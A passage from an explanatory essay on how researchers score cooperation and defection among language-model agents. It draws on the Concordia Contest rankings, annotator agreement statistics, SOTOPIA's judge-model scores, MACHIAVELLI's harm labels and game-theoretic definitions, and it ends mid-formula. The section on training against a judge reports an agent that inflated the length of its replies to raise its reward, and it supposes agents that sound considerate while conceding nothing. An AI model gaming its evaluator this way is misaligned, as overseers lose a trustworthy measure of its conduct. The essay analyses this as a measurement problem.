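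The scores are easier to check when the model identifies an action than when it values one. If the model only has to find the agreed price, a person can usually check its answer against the transcript. If it has to decide how much a good relationship with the other merchant is worth, two careful people may disagree, and neither can show that the model is wrong. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru compared their corruption labels with human judgements, but Smith and colleagues report no such comparison for the reward model's scores.

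A score that depends on a language model can also change when the model does. In a survey after the contest, participants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through, which disrupted their baselines.

### What 0.426 means

The contest attracted 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered the final evaluation. The average rescaled score was 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. Results varied widely between scenarios, and in one the average agent scored close to 90% of the theoretical maximum.

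A score of 0.426 lies 42.6% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. It does not mean that agents cooperated 43% of the time, because the best result for one agent need not be the cooperative one. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 4, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, which rescales to 0.75. Exploiting a cooperator gives the full 1.0, and mutual defection gives 0.25. If the theoretical maximum in a contest scenario worked the same way, a group of perfect cooperators would fall short of it, and a score near 1 would be reason to suspect exploitation.

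The organisers also ran a baseline called the rational agent, which came sixteenth in the evaluation ranking. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, a summary from March 2025, puts 15 submissions above the best baseline. Smith and colleagues found that only five of them performed significantly better than the rational agent, while the other ten had leads small enough to be due to chance. The smaller number came from a statistical model that allowed for some scenarios being harder than others, and it is the better guide to how many teams improved on the baseline.

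### Why the rankings moved

The contest's main ranking used Elo ratings, which come from chess. Smith and colleagues chose them because random differences in the settings make raw scores hard to compare. An Elo rating depends on how often an agent beats others, and takes no account of the margin. On the usual chess scale, an agent rated $R_A$ should beat one rated $R_B$ with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

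In the evaluation phase, in2ai_megamind came first with 1588 and taehun_cgcal fourth with 1564. This 24-point gap corresponds to only a 53% chance that in2ai_megamind would beat taehun_cgcal.

The top five entries and the rational agent then went through a second round called cross-play, in which they met each other. The researchers also recalculated both rounds with voting rules that combine comparisons between agents in different ways. Copeland's method counts how many rivals an agent beats head to head. Ranked Pairs builds an order from the most decisive comparisons first and skips any that would contradict it. In a further experimental method, each run counts as a separate election, so the researchers do not average an agent's repeated runs first. The places were as follows, with tied agents in the order that the published tables give:

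| Agent | Evaluation, Elo | Evaluation, Copeland | Evaluation, Ranked Pairs | Evaluation, run by run | Cross-play, Elo | Cross-play, voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| super_agent | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 2 | 8 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| rational_agent | 16 | 14 | 14 | 17 | 5 | 6 |

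in2ai_megamind won the evaluation phase, but Elo ranked it last of six in cross-play, below the baseline, and ranked the agent that had placed fourth in the evaluation phase first. The voting rules produce the same cross-play winner, but they rank in2ai_megamind fourth and the baseline last. The claim that the evaluation winner did worse than the baseline in cross-play therefore depends on using Elo.

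In2ai_megamind picked one of several "expert" personalities to counter whoever it was facing. Taehun_cgcal looked for common ground with the other agents while keeping its own expected profit in mind. Perhaps the reversal happened because countering works well against the designers' background agents, while finding common ground works better among capable strangers. But this comparison covers only two agents, whose initial ratings were nearly equal, so chance could account for some of the reversal.

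The evaluation columns are a stronger reason for caution, because Taehun_cgcal came second under Copeland's method but thirteenth when every run counted separately, with the same agents and scenarios. Smith and colleagues write that the top three agents were consistently the strongest across all ranking methods, which is true of the cross-play but not of the evaluation phase. Under a different rule, different teams could have reached the final, and the eventual winner might not have been among them.

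More runs and more scenarios would make a ranking more reliable. Trivedi and colleagues ran each final submission in the Melting Pot contest 80 times in each of 51 held-out scenarios, and found very little overlap between the teams' confidence intervals. The game engine also computed the rewards there, so no judge added noise. Adding runs takes more computation in Concordia because every turn requires calls to a language model. With 14 held-out scenarios, a contest can separate a strong group from a weak one more reliably than it can name a winner.

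### When a run has no usable score

Smith and colleagues replaced every score of minus infinity with the scenario's theoretical minimum, because a single such score would make an agent's average minus infinity too. The replacement treats those runs as the worst possible outcome. For example, if the minimum is 0 and an agent scores 0.6 in nine runs and minus infinity in the tenth, its average is 0.54 with the replacement. Excluding the tenth run would raise the average to 0.6.

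Whether this is fair depends on what went wrong. If an agent produces gibberish when its partners need an answer, a bad score is reasonable, because such an agent can't cooperate in practice. If the narrator or the scoring program failed, the agent is penalized for a failure it didn't cause. Smith and colleagues mention that the language models sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, but they don't explain what caused these scores or how often they occurred. A count of failed runs for each agent, like the count of legal orders in Welfare Diplomacy, and a second ranking without those runs would show whether the rule changed any agent's rank.

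### Did the scores measure cooperation?

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. To test it, Smith and colleagues tagged each scenario with the abilities they expected it to require. They did this before the contest began, so nobody could fit the tags to the results. Afterwards, they estimated that five tags each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points: persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination. They argue that a benchmark would show this pattern if it successfully tested these abilities.

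A benchmark that was difficult for other reasons would show the same pattern. Scenarios that call for persuasion tend to have more characters and longer conversations, so a small model may lose track of the plot. Contestants said their hardest problem was the limits of the language model's behaviour and reasoning, including mismatches between what their agents said and what they then did.

The tags are also hard to separate from the settings. In the published list, the convention following tag appears only on Reality Show, and the tags for coordination, hidden information and social networks appear only on Pub Coordination. If every scenario shares the tags of its family, we can't tell from the data whether agents had trouble with conventions or with some other feature of the reality show.

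The researchers then estimated a profile of abilities for each agent, and found that persuasion was the main ability separating the top agents from the rational agent. For this analysis, they kept only the tags that correlated negatively with scores. This is sensible for a model that treats every tag as a difficulty, but it means the profiles can't also be used to confirm that the tags made scenarios harder. The researchers present profiles only for agents whose scores the model predicted reasonably well. For some of the other agents, every prediction method they tried did worse than guessing the agent's average score.

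A more convincing test would change an agent's ability and keep the scenarios the same. If a team removed the part of the agent's program that plans persuasive arguments, its scores should fall in scenarios tagged as requiring persuasion and stay about the same in Haggling, the only family without that tag. If the scores fell in every family, the tag would not be isolating persuasion.

Smith and colleagues had a language model read the logs and rate each agent from 1 to 5 on ten traits, including fairness, empathy, aggressiveness and consistency. They found that the ratings correlated with returns. The meaning of this correlation depends on how the contest computed the returns. If it used a formula, the correlation suggests that agents who seemed fair and consistent also did well for themselves. If a language model judged the outcomes too, the ratings and returns may both reflect the same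 bias, such as one toward polite characters. Even with a formula, the model might rate an agent's earlier conduct more favorably because the log ends in a successful deal.

One published summary of agents' behaviour shows why a number from the transcript is a useful check. A merchant called Maeve tells her customer that she paid two coins for each apple, offers them at one and a half, and later suggests one and a quarter. If she told the truth, she would lose three-quarters of a coin per apple at the lower price. The language model's summary describes her as patient and intending to cooperate, and calls the agreement pragmatic, without mentioning a loss. The researchers had asked the model to describe her negotiating style, not her profit, and she may have been bluffing about the two coins. But a judge scoring her gains would need to notice the purchase price, decide whether to believe it,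 and subtract it from the sale price.

### Judges with more to read

The contest's agents were built on a 9-billion-parameter model from 2024, but better models do not remove the difficulty of interpreting a score without a payoff table. Shi and colleagues used four newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-nano. Their method, HARP, estimates each agent's hidden persona from its actions and uses the estimates to coordinate the group. The strongest variant came closer to the best achievable welfare than any other method without access to the true personas. In a separate test with open-ended dialogue, HARP still updated its estimates, but the score did not improve. Knowing the personas may be of little help in open conversation, or the score may be too coarse to show the benefit. With a payoff table, the researchers can calculate the best possible result and see how much room for improvement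 remains, but they have no such reference point for open-ended dialogue.

A judge might do better with an organised record than with a long transcript. *EvolvingWorld* (Zong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for interactive fiction in which a language model keeps a written account of the world and updates it after every interaction. The model chooses which features to track to suit the story, so in the lobster fishery it could add an entry for the state of Bob's gear even if nobody had planned one. It keeps weak evidence about characters in a separate hidden record until there is enough to justify changing the main profile, so it would not describe Alice as generous in her profile after one friendly remark.

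Such a record could help a judge find the cut line fifty turns after Alice cut it. But a language model writes the record, so it lacks the protection that a program gives a grounded variable, and a mistaken entry could affect every later score. EvolvingWorld also has its own judge model, which rates whole stories on 20 measures of how well the characters and the world develop. A convincing betrayal could therefore rate as highly as a fair agreement.

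## Annotating the transcript afterwards

Researchers who annotate a transcript after the run can read the whole story before deciding what to count. They can ask whether Alice broke the agreement, or whether Carol helped Bob even though it left her worse off, and an annotator can usually point to the passage that supports the answer.

The agents also can't react to the measure if the researchers keep the rubric from them until the last turn. This avoids the hints and previews that influenced GovSim's fishers and Rehm's voters.

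Relabelling also lets researchers compare two definitions of cooperation fairly, because they can apply both to the same story. In a rerun, any change in the result might come from the narrator rather than the new definition. Someone who finds Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru's one-segment rule too strict could instead use the same labels to calculate the share of corrupt segments.

The same freedom makes it easy to try one rubric after another until the results look good. Researchers can guard against this by settling the rubric on a separate set of transcripts and reporting any later changes. No rubric can recover what the narrator never wrote down, such as whether Bob noticed the extra traps.

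The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the unit to label, such as an utterance, an act or a whole episode.
2. Write the rubric, preferably with examples of difficult cases.
3. Have at least two annotators label the same material independently.
4. Measure how well they agree, and revise the rubric if they don't.
5. Combine the labels into a score.

### Weights for events between countries

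Political scientists were coding cooperation from text long before language models. The World Event/Interaction Survey (WEIS), which Charles McClelland led, covered the years 1966 to 1978 and sorted what governments did to one another into numbered types, such as threats, visits and offers of aid. To turn these acts into a monthly measure of how two countries were getting on, researchers had to decide how many friendly visits make up for a threat. Goldstein (1992), in *A Conflict-Cooperation Scale for WEIS Events Data*, based a set of weights on the views of a small panel of international relations faculty. An online list, *Goldstein Scale for WEIS Data*, includes these:

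| Event | Weight |
|---|---|
| Military attack, clash or assault | −10.0 |
| Threat that specifies force | −7.0 |
| Halting a negotiation | −3.8 |
| Explaining or stating a policy | 0.0 |
| Surrendering or yielding to an order | 0.6 |
| Expressing regret or apologising | 1.8 |
| Promising material support | 5.2 |
| Making a substantive agreement | 6.5 |
| Extending economic aid | 7.4 |
| Extending military assistance | 8.3 |

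These weights capture a difference that a count of lobsters misses. If Bob threatens to sink Alice's boat and she removes her extra traps, the two acts score a total of −6.4. If they settle the matter by agreement, the score is 6.5.

Adding the weights can also hide hostile acts. A month with one military attack, one grant of economic aid and one promise of material support totals +2.6, which looks mildly friendly. Because the scale describes relations between two parties, it gives its highest weight to military assistance even when the recipient uses it against a third party. Alice and Bob, for example, could score well for helping each other drive Carol out of the fishery.

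Goldstein then used the new weights to repeat several earlier studies of reciprocity between great powers, and found a slight increase in statistical significance. This is the practical advantage of scoring afterwards, since the same events can be scored again with different weights.

A newer coding scheme, CAMEO, was designed to fix structural flaws in WEIS and to suit the world after the Cold War. Researchers at first carried Goldstein's weights over to its categories ad hoc. *Scaling CAMEO* describes replacement weights based on a survey of 158 students at two universities. Both sets of weights are opinions, the first from professors and the second from students, but they are public and anyone can recalculate the results with different ones.

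*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) applied a similar idea to simulated governments. Language-model agents chose the actions, another language model narrated the consequences, and the researchers scored escalation by the type of action. The narration therefore cannot change how an attack is scored, but it can change the total indirectly, because the description of the damage may affect what the other governments do next.

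### Utterance, act or episode

Goldstein's weights apply to single acts, but a promise may look cooperative until the agent breaks it ten turns later. An annotator who labels the whole episode can take the broken promise into account, but their judgement will be vaguer and harder to check against any one passage.

*Who Speaks Next?* (Nonomura and Mori, 2024) used three units on the same conversations. Its agents played four characters discussing a murder on an island, one of whom was the murderer and wanted to avoid detection. The researchers compared three rules for choosing the next speaker and generated 50 ten-turn conversations under each. With equal turns, everyone spoke equally often in random order. With self-selection, the agent that rated its own contribution as most important spoke next. The third rule worked like self-selection, except that a character who was asked a question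 had to answer it.

GPT-4 labelled individual utterances that disrupted the conversation, for example by ignoring a question. It also rated how cooperative each conversation was overall, from 1 to 5. The researchers themselves awarded 1 point for disclosing a fact from a character's instructions, 3 for disclosing a sensitive one, and 10 for revealing who committed a murder.

The rule that made characters answer questions did best on all three measures. The choice of unit mattered more for the equal-turns rule, which looked nearly as good as the best rule on cooperativeness ratings alone. Its ratings peaked at 4, close to the best rule's 4s and 5s, but its disclosure points clustered around 4, about the same as self-selection and half the best rule's 8.

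The characters had the same goals under every rule, so the higher cooperativeness ratings came from a change in who spoke when. The disclosure points have a different limitation as a measure of welfare. If the murderer confesses, the conversation scores 10 points, even though she has just lost the game.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators read 100 acts from the lobster fishery and label each as defection or not:

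| | Second annotator: defection | Second annotator: not defection |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: defection** | 5 | 5 |
| **First annotator: not defection** | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 acts, which sounds impressive. But defection is rare, and two people who each applied that label to a random tenth of the acts would agree on most of the others by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

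Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Since $p_e = 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$, kappa is 0.08 divided by 0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa gives a fairer picture than the observed agreement here, because the annotators agreed on only five of the 15 acts that at least one of them labelled as defection.

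Several other statistics are also called kappa. Randolph's kappa assumes that an annotator labelling at random would use every label equally often. With two labels, that makes the expected agreement 0.5 and raises the result for the same table to 0.80. A paper that reports a kappa of 0.80 for a rare behaviour should therefore specify which kind it used.

### Coding real fisheries

Researchers have done the same with written accounts of real communities. *Challenges and opportunities in coding the commons* (Ratajczyk, Brady and colleagues, 2016) describes how a team coded 69 case studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems to learn which combinations of conditions go with successful management of a shared resource. The conditions came from Elinor Ostrom's work and included clear boundaries, monitoring and graduated penalties for rule-breakers.

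Usually three coders answered 57 questions about each case and recorded the passages that supported their answers. The coders for each case then met to agree on a single set of codes. One question was about the level of trust among the resource's users, so the team could rate trust on a scale without the fishers seeing the rating.

Ratajczyk and colleagues counted a case as successful if people used the resource sustainably and there was no conflict among them. This criterion is stricter than survival in GovSim. The earlier study that supplied the cases instead required successful long-term environmental management, which Ratajczyk and colleagues found hard to judge because most of the cases described only a short period. This problem, along with missing details about how the earlier team had chosen and divided its cases, made the earlier results difficult to reproduce.

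They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, among other statistics. Alpha is similar to kappa but works with missing answers and any number of coders. The literature they cite treats 0.70 as acceptable and values above 0.80 as high. They report that many of their values exceeded 0.65, and call this defensible given how subjective some questions were. Dividing their published totals by the 13 coding teams gives averages of about 0.65 for questions about boundaries, 0.57 for overall success, and 0.43 for whether governance was organised in several nested layers, which are all below 0.70.

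They attribute the difference between boundaries and nested governance to how much the coders had to infer. In the lobster fishery, annotators would probably agree that Alice set twenty traps after dark but disagree about whether she meant to cheat. A study of cooperation needs both kinds of label and should report agreement on each separately.

The coders settled their disagreements through discussion, but Ratajczyk and colleagues suspect that this favored those who argued more forcefully. Ratajczyk and colleagues also found signs of coder drift, in which coders gradually change how they apply the rules. Some coders seem to have considered more than the agreed outcome measures when judging overall success. The team recommends testing agreement on a sample before coding everything, checking it again partway through, and publishing the final agreement figures with the rubric.

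A judge model with a fixed version should drift less than a research assistant who gets tired. But running the same model twice is not the same as having two independent annotators, because both runs may make the same mistake. Agreement between the runs shows that the model is consistent, but its annotations must still be compared with people's to find out whether they are right.

### SOTOPIA

In *SOTOPIA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) made such a comparison for a large set of simulated social encounters. They used GPT-4 to help create 90 scenarios and 40 characters, then checked and corrected the results by hand. Each scenario brings two characters together for up to 20 turns. On each turn an agent can speak, make a gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave.

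The program adds each action to the history as the agent wrote it, with no narrator to decide whether an attempt succeeds. This keeps a narrator's preferences out of the results, but the annotators have to infer the consequences of each action.

Each agent has a private goal. In one scenario, the seller is asking $100 for an antique chair and wants to get $90, while the buyer wants to pay $80. The annotators see both goals, so they can recognise a concession that the other character can't.

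After the episode, human annotators or GPT-4 follow the same instructions to score each character on seven dimensions. The table gives each dimension's range, the agreement among human annotators (Randolph's kappa, after grouping the scores into five bins), and, for episodes in which models played the characters, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average human scores.

| Dimension | Range | What it scores | Human agreement | GPT-4 correlation |
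|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its private goal | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Gains or losses of money, goods or prospects | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved or suffered | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the behaviour was natural and in character | 0.20 | 0.45 |
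| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | How much new and important information it gained | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke norms or laws | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it gave away something it wanted to hide | 0.95 | 0.22 |

Zhou and colleagues accepted 43 of 235 applicants as annotators, assigned two to each of 222 episodes, and gave them examples of good and bad answers. On their scales, a pizza is worth 1 point of material benefit. A relationship score of 5 is for changes as large as strangers becoming best friends, so just reaching an agreement earns 0 or 1. A social rules score of −10 means a serious crime.

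On secrets, the human annotators agreed almost perfectly with one another, but GPT-4's scores barely correlated with theirs, probably because characters rarely gave anything away. Annotators can reach high agreement by giving nearly everyone a 0, and Randolph's kappa doesn't correct for this. A high correlation, however, depends on recognising the few leaks and judging how serious they were. On goal completion, individual annotators often chose different bins, yet GPT-4's scores correlated strongly with their average. Averaging removed some of the noise, and GPT-4's scores only had to rise and fall with the average to produce a high correlation.

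When GPT-4's ratings differed from people's, they tended to be higher, especially for social rules and secrets. GPT-4 gave Llama-2's characters an average of −0.11 for social rules, while human annotators, who rated a sample of the episodes, gave them −0.67. The average scores for goal completion don't suggest that GPT-4 favoured characters it had played itself. Its characters led GPT-3.5's by 1.2 points in GPT-4's ratings and by 2.1 in the human ones.

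The researchers also tried giving GPT-4 a more detailed rubric that described each part of each scale, but most correlations stayed about the same or fell, and the one for social rules went from 0.33 to −0.59. Rescoring old transcripts with a rubric that looks better is easy, but the validation of the old rubric doesn't apply to the new one.

They conclude that GPT-4 can, with some caution, stand in for human judgement on some dimensions. When people played the characters, GPT-4's ratings still correlated strongly with human ratings only on goal completion, at 0.78. These results apply to a 2023 version of GPT-4. Later research has tested judge models more severely and developed ways to correct for their errors.

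None of the seven dimensions is cooperation, and the best-validated one, goal completion, can give the more cooperative character a lower score. In a set of 20 difficult scenarios, people scored 5.95 for goal completion when playing against GPT-4, which scored 4.85. Zhou and colleagues noticed that when two characters had to choose music, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each pick a few songs, whereas people kept pressing for what they wanted. When bargaining as a buyer, GPT-4 sometimes opened with its target price, which left it nothing to concede. Many people would call GPT-4 the more cooperative partner in those examples.

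### What an average hides

Zhou and colleagues also report an overall score, the plain average of the seven dimensions. Although every dimension has a ten-point range, those whose scores vary more have more effect on the ranking.

In GPT-4's ratings, GPT-4 itself averaged 3.31 overall and the weakest model, MPT-30b-chat, averaged 1.87. Goal completion and believability account for about two-thirds of that gap. Social rules and secrets are two of the seven dimensions in the overall score, but they contribute almost nothing to the gap because all the models scored close to zero on both.

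Averaging also lets a gain on one scale offset misconduct on another. Suppose a seller lies about a car's brakes and gets −6 for social rules, but the sale raises his goal completion from 2 to 9. His overall score goes up by a seventh of a point because one point counts the same on every scale, even though nobody decided that the sale makes up for the lie.

The start and end points of the ranges don't affect the ranking, but they do affect percentage improvements. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an overall SOTOPIA score of 3.76 for GPT-4o. An agent that scored half a point more would be 13% better. If all seven ranges ran from 0 to 10, the same behaviour would score 8.05, and half a point would be a 6% improvement.

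Rescaling each dimension by how much its scores vary would give secrets more influence, but GPT-4's scores for secrets match human judgement least. Reporting the dimensions separately is better. If a study needs a single number, the researchers should choose the weights openly and check whether the ranking holds under other reasonable weights.

### Labels for harm

Pan and colleagues (2023) instead labelled scenes and actions in advance for MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark made from text-based games. A program could then score any path an agent took by looking up the labels. This was possible because the scenes already existed, whereas in a narrated simulation nobody can label Bob's cut line until the narrator has written it.

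*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) sets out the benchmark's measures. An ethical violation is an action that breaks one of a set of predefined moral rules, and there are thirteen types. Power adds up gains measured in watts, money, well-being and influence, so it has the same weighting problem as SOTOPIA's average. Disutility concerns harm to other characters:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[u(c_i) < 0]$$

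In this formula $u(c_i)$ is the effect on others' well-being in scene $i$, and the bracket equals 1 if that effect is negative and 0 otherwise. The score is the number of scenes in which the agent made others worse off, however badly. An agent that insults somebody in three scenes gets 3, and one that burns down a village in one scene gets 1. Rebuilding the village would not lower the score, because benefits count as 0. The measure is useful for finding agents that often do harm, but it cannot show whether the other characters ended up better or worse off.

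Counts also tend to grow with the length of the game. Under Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru's one-segment rule, if a judge wrongly flagged 1% of clean segments, independently of one another, an honest run would have an 18% chance of counting as a failure with 20 segments and a 63% chance with 100. A rate per segment avoids this, though it can make one serious crime in a long, quiet run look trivial.

### Training on the score

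Later researchers have used both benchmarks to change how agents behave. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* steers agents already in use and tests them on ten MACHIAVELLI games that cover the ethical labels well. Wang and colleagues trained small language models on social encounters, basing the reward on a judge model's rating of how much each reply helped the agent reach its goal. They report task performance up to 15.6% higher than GPT-4o's.

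Such training removes one of the main advantages of scoring afterwards. The agents may never read the rubric, but the training adjusts them to produce whatever the judge scores highly. In an early version, Wang and colleagues found that the model wrote longer and longer replies without really improving its strategy. They added a length penalty, which worked because length is easy to notice and count. An agent that had learned to sound considerate while conceding nothing would be much harder to detect, especially if the same judge also gave the final score.

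## What makes an act cooperation or defection when no payoffs are given

In an invented episode, Alice, Bob and Carol meet one Sunday and agree that each will land at most 10 lobsters that month. Alice promises to keep to the limit. She then lands 15, while Bob and Carol land 10 each. Before anyone can sell a lobster, the narrator has a storm destroy the entire catch. A researcher who wants to know whether Alice cooperated could score the episode in three ways:

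| What the researcher scores | Finding | Verdict on Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Catch recorded by the program | Alice landed 15 and the others 10 each | She defected |
| Outcome rated by a judge model | All three fishers lost everything | She gained nothing, so there is no sign of defection |
| Talk at the meeting, labelled by an annotator | Alice promised restraint | She cooperated |

The verdicts differ because the catch shows what Alice did, the rating shows how things turned out, and the annotation records what she said she intended. Small changes to each method would change its verdict. If the program counts money at the end of the month instead of lobsters landed, all three fishers have none, and the score no longer reflects the breach. An annotator who reads the whole episode would notice the broken promise. Running the simulation more times would not show which verdict is right, because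 the verdicts are based on different definitions of defection.

### Gaining at the group's expense

For game theorists, the episode as told leaves out what matters most, which is how much each fisher stood to gain or lose. In a forum post, Turner (2020), in *What counts as defection?*, turned the informal idea that a defector gains at the group's expense into a formal definition. It starts from a strategy profile $\mathbf{s}$, a list of what every player does, and asks what happens if player $i$ alone switches to action $a$. The switch is a defection if it meets two conditions:

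$$P_i(a, \mathbf{s}_{-i}) > P_i(s_i, \mathbf{s}_{-i})$$

$$\sum_j \alpha_j P_j(a, \mathbf{s}_{-i}) < \sum_j \alpha_j P_j(s_i, \mathbf{s}_{-i})$$

Here $P_j$ is the payoff to player $j$, $\mathbf{s}_{-i}$ is what everybody except $i$ does, and $\alpha_j$ is player $j$'s weight. The first condition is that the player gains, and the second is that the group's weighted total falls. Cooperation means keeping to the profile when somebody could have defected.

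To test this on Alice, we need payoffs, so suppose that whenever a fisher takes five lobsters over the limit, all three fishers catch three fewer the next month. Without a storm, Alice gains five lobsters from her breach and loses three the next month, so she ends up two ahead. Bob and Carol each lose three, and the group loses four in total. With equal weights, Alice has defected from the Sunday agreement.

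She loses her extra lobsters in the storm, but the damage to the stock remains. She ends up three lobsters worse off than if she had kept her promise, so the first condition fails. Judged by the outcome, she made a mistake that hurt everyone, including herself.

It seems odd that weather after the fact could acquit her. Game theorists normally deal with chance by averaging over it, so what matters is how likely a storm was when she set her traps. If the probability of a storm that month is $q$, her expected gain is

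$$5(1-q) - 3 = 2 - 5q$$

which is positive only if $q$ is below 0.4. The group's expected total falls whatever $q$ is. Her act is therefore a defection in a fishery where storms are rare and a blunder in one where they ruin every second month. In a narrated simulation, however, nobody has written down $q$. It depends on how often the language model chooses to continue the story with a storm.

The definition also requires choosing a profile to compare the act with. After Alice's breach, Bob could take 15 lobsters too. He would gain two and the group would lose another four, so he would be defecting against the situation Alice created, though most people would call that retaliation or self-protection. If the profile is the Sunday agreement, his act is at least judged against the same baseline as hers. Turner shows that nobody can defect against a Nash equilibrium, a profile in which no player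 can gain by changing strategy alone. If everyone in a village has overfished for years and no one would gain by stopping alone, the village has no defectors relative to its current practice.

The definition does not refer to promises. Ordinary Diplomacy has a fixed total, so a player who breaks an alliance and seizes a partner's territory has not defected, at least if all players have equal weight. A researcher studying honesty would want to count that betrayal, but one studying whether agents waste what they could share would have no reason to.

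Whether Alice counts as a defector also depends on the weights. She gains two lobsters and the others lose six between them, so if each lobster she gained counted more than three times as much as each one they lost, the weighted total would rise and she would not be a defector.

### Acting as a fisher like Alice would

Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that Concordia's agents choose without comparing payoffs. They draw on the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who held that people act as though they were answering three questions: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. March and Olsen called this the logic of appropriateness and contrasted it with the logic of consequence. On this account, Alice may have set extra traps because her biography describes someone who has always resented quotas, without working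 out that 15 lobsters now and 7 next month come to more than 10 and 10.

They object that game theory requires everything to be expressed in a payoff matrix, which the modeller can fill in only by knowing or assuming how everyone's actions combine to create incentives.

This is a good reason not to make the agents maximise a number, but the researcher may still need numbers to call an act a defection. An agent who acts from habit still comes home with more lobsters or fewer, and her neighbours still bear the consequences, so Dawes's external payoffs apply to her as much as to someone who calculates. The economist Thomas Schelling (2010) supports this reading of payoffs in *Game Theory*, where he called the payoff matrix an accounting device and compared it to the equals sign in algebra. A researcher can use the matrix to record payoffs even if the agents never consult it.

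The disagreement is also narrower than it appears, because Vezhnevets and colleagues claim only that their approach avoids specifying payoffs at the outset. A researcher can still estimate them afterwards. They also list social dilemmas and commons problems among Concordia's uses, and both terms refer to a pattern of gains and losses.

Their best argument draws on theories of social construction, which hold that the worth of a thing depends largely on how other people regard it, as with fashions and financial bubbles. If Bob and Carol come to despise anyone who lands more than ten lobsters, a catch of 15 may be worth less to Alice than a catch of 10. This can happen halfway through a run, and a payoff table written beforehand would not reflect the change. That is a reason to measure payoffs late or more than once instead of fixing them early.

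One could go further and define defection by appropriateness alone, as breaking a rule that applies to someone in one's position. Vezhnevets and colleagues do not propose this, but it fits their account of choice. Alice would then have defected when she landed her eleventh lobster, whether or not a storm followed, and the treacherous ally in Diplomacy would have defected too. But a local rule can be bad for the group. If custom in the village is to land as many lobsters as the boat will hold, Carol breaks the rule by stopping at ten. A researcher who did not want to call her a defector would have to ask whether the custom serves the fishers, and so would have to consider gains and losses again.

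### Sorting strategies in advance

For the Concordia Contest, Smith and colleagues describe each environment formally as a game with states, observations and actions but no rewards. This description does not determine which strategies are cooperative, so they divide the possible strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones beforehand, using prior knowledge of what counts as cooperative behaviour.

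For the fishery, they might classify keeping to ten lobsters as cooperative and exceeding ten as non-cooperative. Alice would then count as a defector in every run, whatever the weather. The rule is easy to apply, and the researcher cannot adjust it after seeing the results. But it can misclassify an act, for example if Carol is ill and asks Alice to catch part of her share.

Classifying a single act is also not enough to classify the strategy behind it. Suppose Bob's strategy is to keep to the limit for as long as the others do. If he takes 15 lobsters after Alice's breach, his act looks non-cooperative, although this kind of conditional cooperation often holds agreements together. To classify his strategy, a researcher has to know what he would have done if Alice had kept her word. Contest designers know this about the background agents because they wrote them, but they cannot learn it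 about a submitted agent from a single transcript.

Smith and colleagues trace the two-way division to Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. He studied either-or choices that affect other people, such as whether to wear a helmet in a hockey game or whether to fish without limit. But he did not use the labels to decide which situations were dilemmas. He called the two choices Left and Right, and defined a many-person prisoner's dilemma by its payoffs:

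1. Everyone has the same two choices and the same payoffs.
2. One choice is better for each person, whatever the others do.
3. Each person is better off the more of the others make the opposite choice.
4. There is some number $k$, greater than 1, such that if at least $k$ people make the less attractive choice, they do better than if everyone had made the more attractive one.

The invented stock rule makes the lobster fishery such a dilemma. This table gives Alice's catch over two months without storms:

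| Other fishers who keep to the limit | Alice keeps to it | Alice takes 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 22 |
| 1 | 17 | 19 |
| 0 | 14 | 16 |

In every row, Alice gets two more lobsters by overfishing, but if all three overfish they get 16 each instead of 20. Here $k$ is 2. If Bob and Carol keep to the limit while Alice overfishes, they get 17 each, which is still better than 16. So it makes some sense for the two of them to keep the agreement after she breaks it, although each would get more by breaking it too.

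In other fisheries, it may be impossible to reach $k$. In Schelling's whaling example, if enough ships hunt without limit, no number of whalers will be better off for showing restraint. Those who do would still be cooperators under a fixed label. Schelling adds in a footnote that when the two choices have no names, we must take one as the status quo before we can say whether Right helps other people or Left harms them. So whether Alice harmed Bob by taking 15 lobsters or merely declined to do him a favour depends on whether ten was already the accepted limit.

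### Estimating payoffs by rerunning the episode

Narrated simulations have one great advantage over real fishing villages, which is that a researcher can go back to Sunday evening and try again. This makes it possible to estimate payoffs that nobody specified:

1. Save the complete state of the simulation just before the fishers act, including the memories of the agents and the narrator.
2. Fix what each fisher does, for example that Alice takes 15 lobsters while Bob and Carol take 10.
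3. Let the agents and the narrator continue to the end of the episode, and record an outcome for each fisher.
4. Repeat this many times and average the outcomes.
5. Do the same for every other combination of choices, then check whether the averages form a social dilemma.

If $u_i^{(k)}$ is the outcome for fisher $i$ in rerun $k$, the estimated payoff for a combination of choices $\mathbf{c}$ is

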